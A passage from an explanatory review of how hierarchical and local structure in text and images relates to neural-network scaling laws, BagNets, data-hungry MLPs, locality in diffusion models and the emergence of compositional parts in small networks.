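If the model makes good use of everything within this distance, its loss is close to the uncertainty that remains with n* tokens of context. The excess over the lowest possible loss then falls as P^(−α), with

α = γ/(2β).

The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

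| Text | γ | β | Predicted α | Text needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 140 times as much |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch and fitted exponents to the learning curves, starting from the smallest training sets. The 95% confidence intervals of the measured exponents overlapped the predicted range in fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all 8 points on WikiText. The WikiText prediction is fairly loose, since its error range runs from about 65 to 390 times as much text. As a stricter check, they plotted the loss for each context length separately. After the rescaling the theory prescribes, these curves fell onto a single curve.

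One of the formula's two inputs, γ, is not entirely independent of the models. Long contexts are too varied to count directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models at different context lengths. Several architectures, including some that are not transformers, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ does describe the text. The tests also cover only dependencies over a few tens of tokens, while current models have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

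The prediction does not require the data to be hierarchical. Hierarchical grammars can produce both power laws, but the formula would be the same if the laws had another origin. Structure matters indirectly, through the assumption that the network quickly learns to use the context within n*. Measurements on TinyStories supported this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to violate it, as these methods do on artificial grammars, but they compare the formula only with learning curves from deep transformers. The result is good evidence that more text helps a model by revealing correlations over longer distances, as in the grammar experiments, but much weaker evidence that those correlations come from a tree structure.

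### Recognising photographs from small patches

If photographs have a deep hierarchy, a network that ignores how distant parts fit together should do badly. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks, which they call BagNets, by changing a ResNet so that each output of its last convolutional layer depends on one small patch. A BagNet scores every patch for every class and then averages the scores. The score for a class is

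f(x) = average of g(x_u) over all positions u,

which is a sum of local terms with the same function g at every position. Where the patches are in the image makes no difference.

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, they did so for 80.5%, matching AlexNet, the deep network from 2012. VGG-16, an ordinary deep convolutional network, reached 90.1%, and still reached 79.4% on images that an algorithm had scrambled into textures, which preserved the local features but destroyed the overall shape.

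Some of the local cues have little to do with the object. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding up their catch.

These results show that high accuracy on ImageNet is not evidence that a network combines parts across the whole image. Depth may still be necessary, because a BagNet is itself a deep network, and a 33 × 33 colour patch contains 3,267 numbers, so g may well be hierarchical. Allowing five guesses at the right class also makes the test lenient.

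More accurate networks seem to use longer-range structure. Brendel and Bethge covered patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the sum was close to the joint effect for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but it was less close in deeper and more accurate networks. The last few points of accuracy may therefore depend on how distant parts combine.

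A benchmark that models can largely solve with local cues cannot show whether they use the arrangement of an object's parts, so researchers have turned to tests of this arrangement, called configural shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) sets out to compare 86 pretrained models on such a test, with BagNets, which have access only to local features, as controls. According to *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025), earlier studies found that vision transformers also focus more on texture than on shape and fail to capture how parts fit together. Their attention can connect any two parts of an image, but evidently they do not always learn to use these connections. The paper reports that directing attention within objects improves how well the models capture overall shape.

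### Networks with little built-in locality

Vision transformers challenge Poggio's account because they do well without a built-in local hierarchy. They cut the image into patches and let all patches exchange information in every attention layer. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) point out in *Scaling MLPs* that some built-in structure remains, since the network starts from patches and processes each with the same weights. They also note that transformers outperform convolutional networks only with very large training sets.

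A plain fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), has even less built-in structure. It would learn just as well if someone rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way. Bachmann and colleagues trained deep MLPs on standard image sets and got the following test accuracies.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained only on the dataset itself | 75.4% | 31.7% |
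| ResNet18, trained only on the dataset itself | 93.2% | 69.7% |
| Larger MLP, first trained on 12 million other labelled images | 94.2% | 43.3% |

Averaging the larger MLP's predictions over altered copies of each test image raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 95.5%. So a network without built-in locality can match a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 if it is trained on far more images, but it remained well behind on ImageNet.

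A smaller MLP reached 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on unaltered images, and 91.5% when the researchers cropped, mirrored and blended the images at random. The MLP can learn from random crops to recognize the same object in many positions, which a convolutional network doesn't have to learn from examples.

This is roughly what we would expect from the Random Hierarchy Model, where deep fully connected networks could learn the grammar but needed about d times as many labelled examples. The MLPs are also deep, so their success isn't evidence against depth. It does show that building locality into the architecture saves data but isn't required. However, any account in which locality is useful and learnable would predict the same result, whether or not the local parts form a hierarchy.

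Researchers disagree about whether locality in image generators comes from the network or from the data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) derives a formula for the best denoiser that uses only local patches and treats all positions alike. With patch sizes matched to those of the trained networks, the formula accurately predicts the individual images that convolutional models generate on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, which suggests that locality comes from the architecture. But *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that denoisers with different architectures also become local, which suggests that locality comes from the statistics of the images.

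*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) considers it likely that both contribute. It argues that a network can combine familiar objects in new ways once it has learned a local structure by any means. In support, it cites methods that improve pictures of several objects by forcing image generators to work more locally, though most of these methods were designed to give users more control over the layout, not to test the theory.

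### When training finds reusable parts

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (June 2026), Do, Shah and colleagues study when gradient descent organises a fully connected network into parts. Each network in their experiments draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Well-organised sparse networks already exist for pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, because users of the website Picbreeder evolved them by repeatedly selecting the images they liked. Gradient descent can reproduce these pictures closely, but usually with tangled internal features.

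To measure the difference, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the fraction of nonzero weights for which the answer was yes. They then removed units that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest, which in one case reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer and more symmetrical. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while this method always scored at least 0.05, so the score depended on which connections remained and not just how many.

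The score also depended on depth. When the researchers added or removed up to three layers, it peaked at a different depth for each picture and dropped quickly on either side. By contrast, extra layers made little difference to the test error of fully connected networks on the Random Hierarchy Model.

The two results are compatible because a network can reach a low test error without a tidy internal structure. A network that draws one picture never has to handle a new one, so a tangled solution does not hurt its performance. In the grammar experiments, by contrast, networks had to group synonyms to classify new strings. Do and colleagues studied only small MLPs and no classification tasks, so their results do not settle whether an MLP trained on 12 million photographs finds reusable local parts. Answering that would take similar measurements inside such a network.
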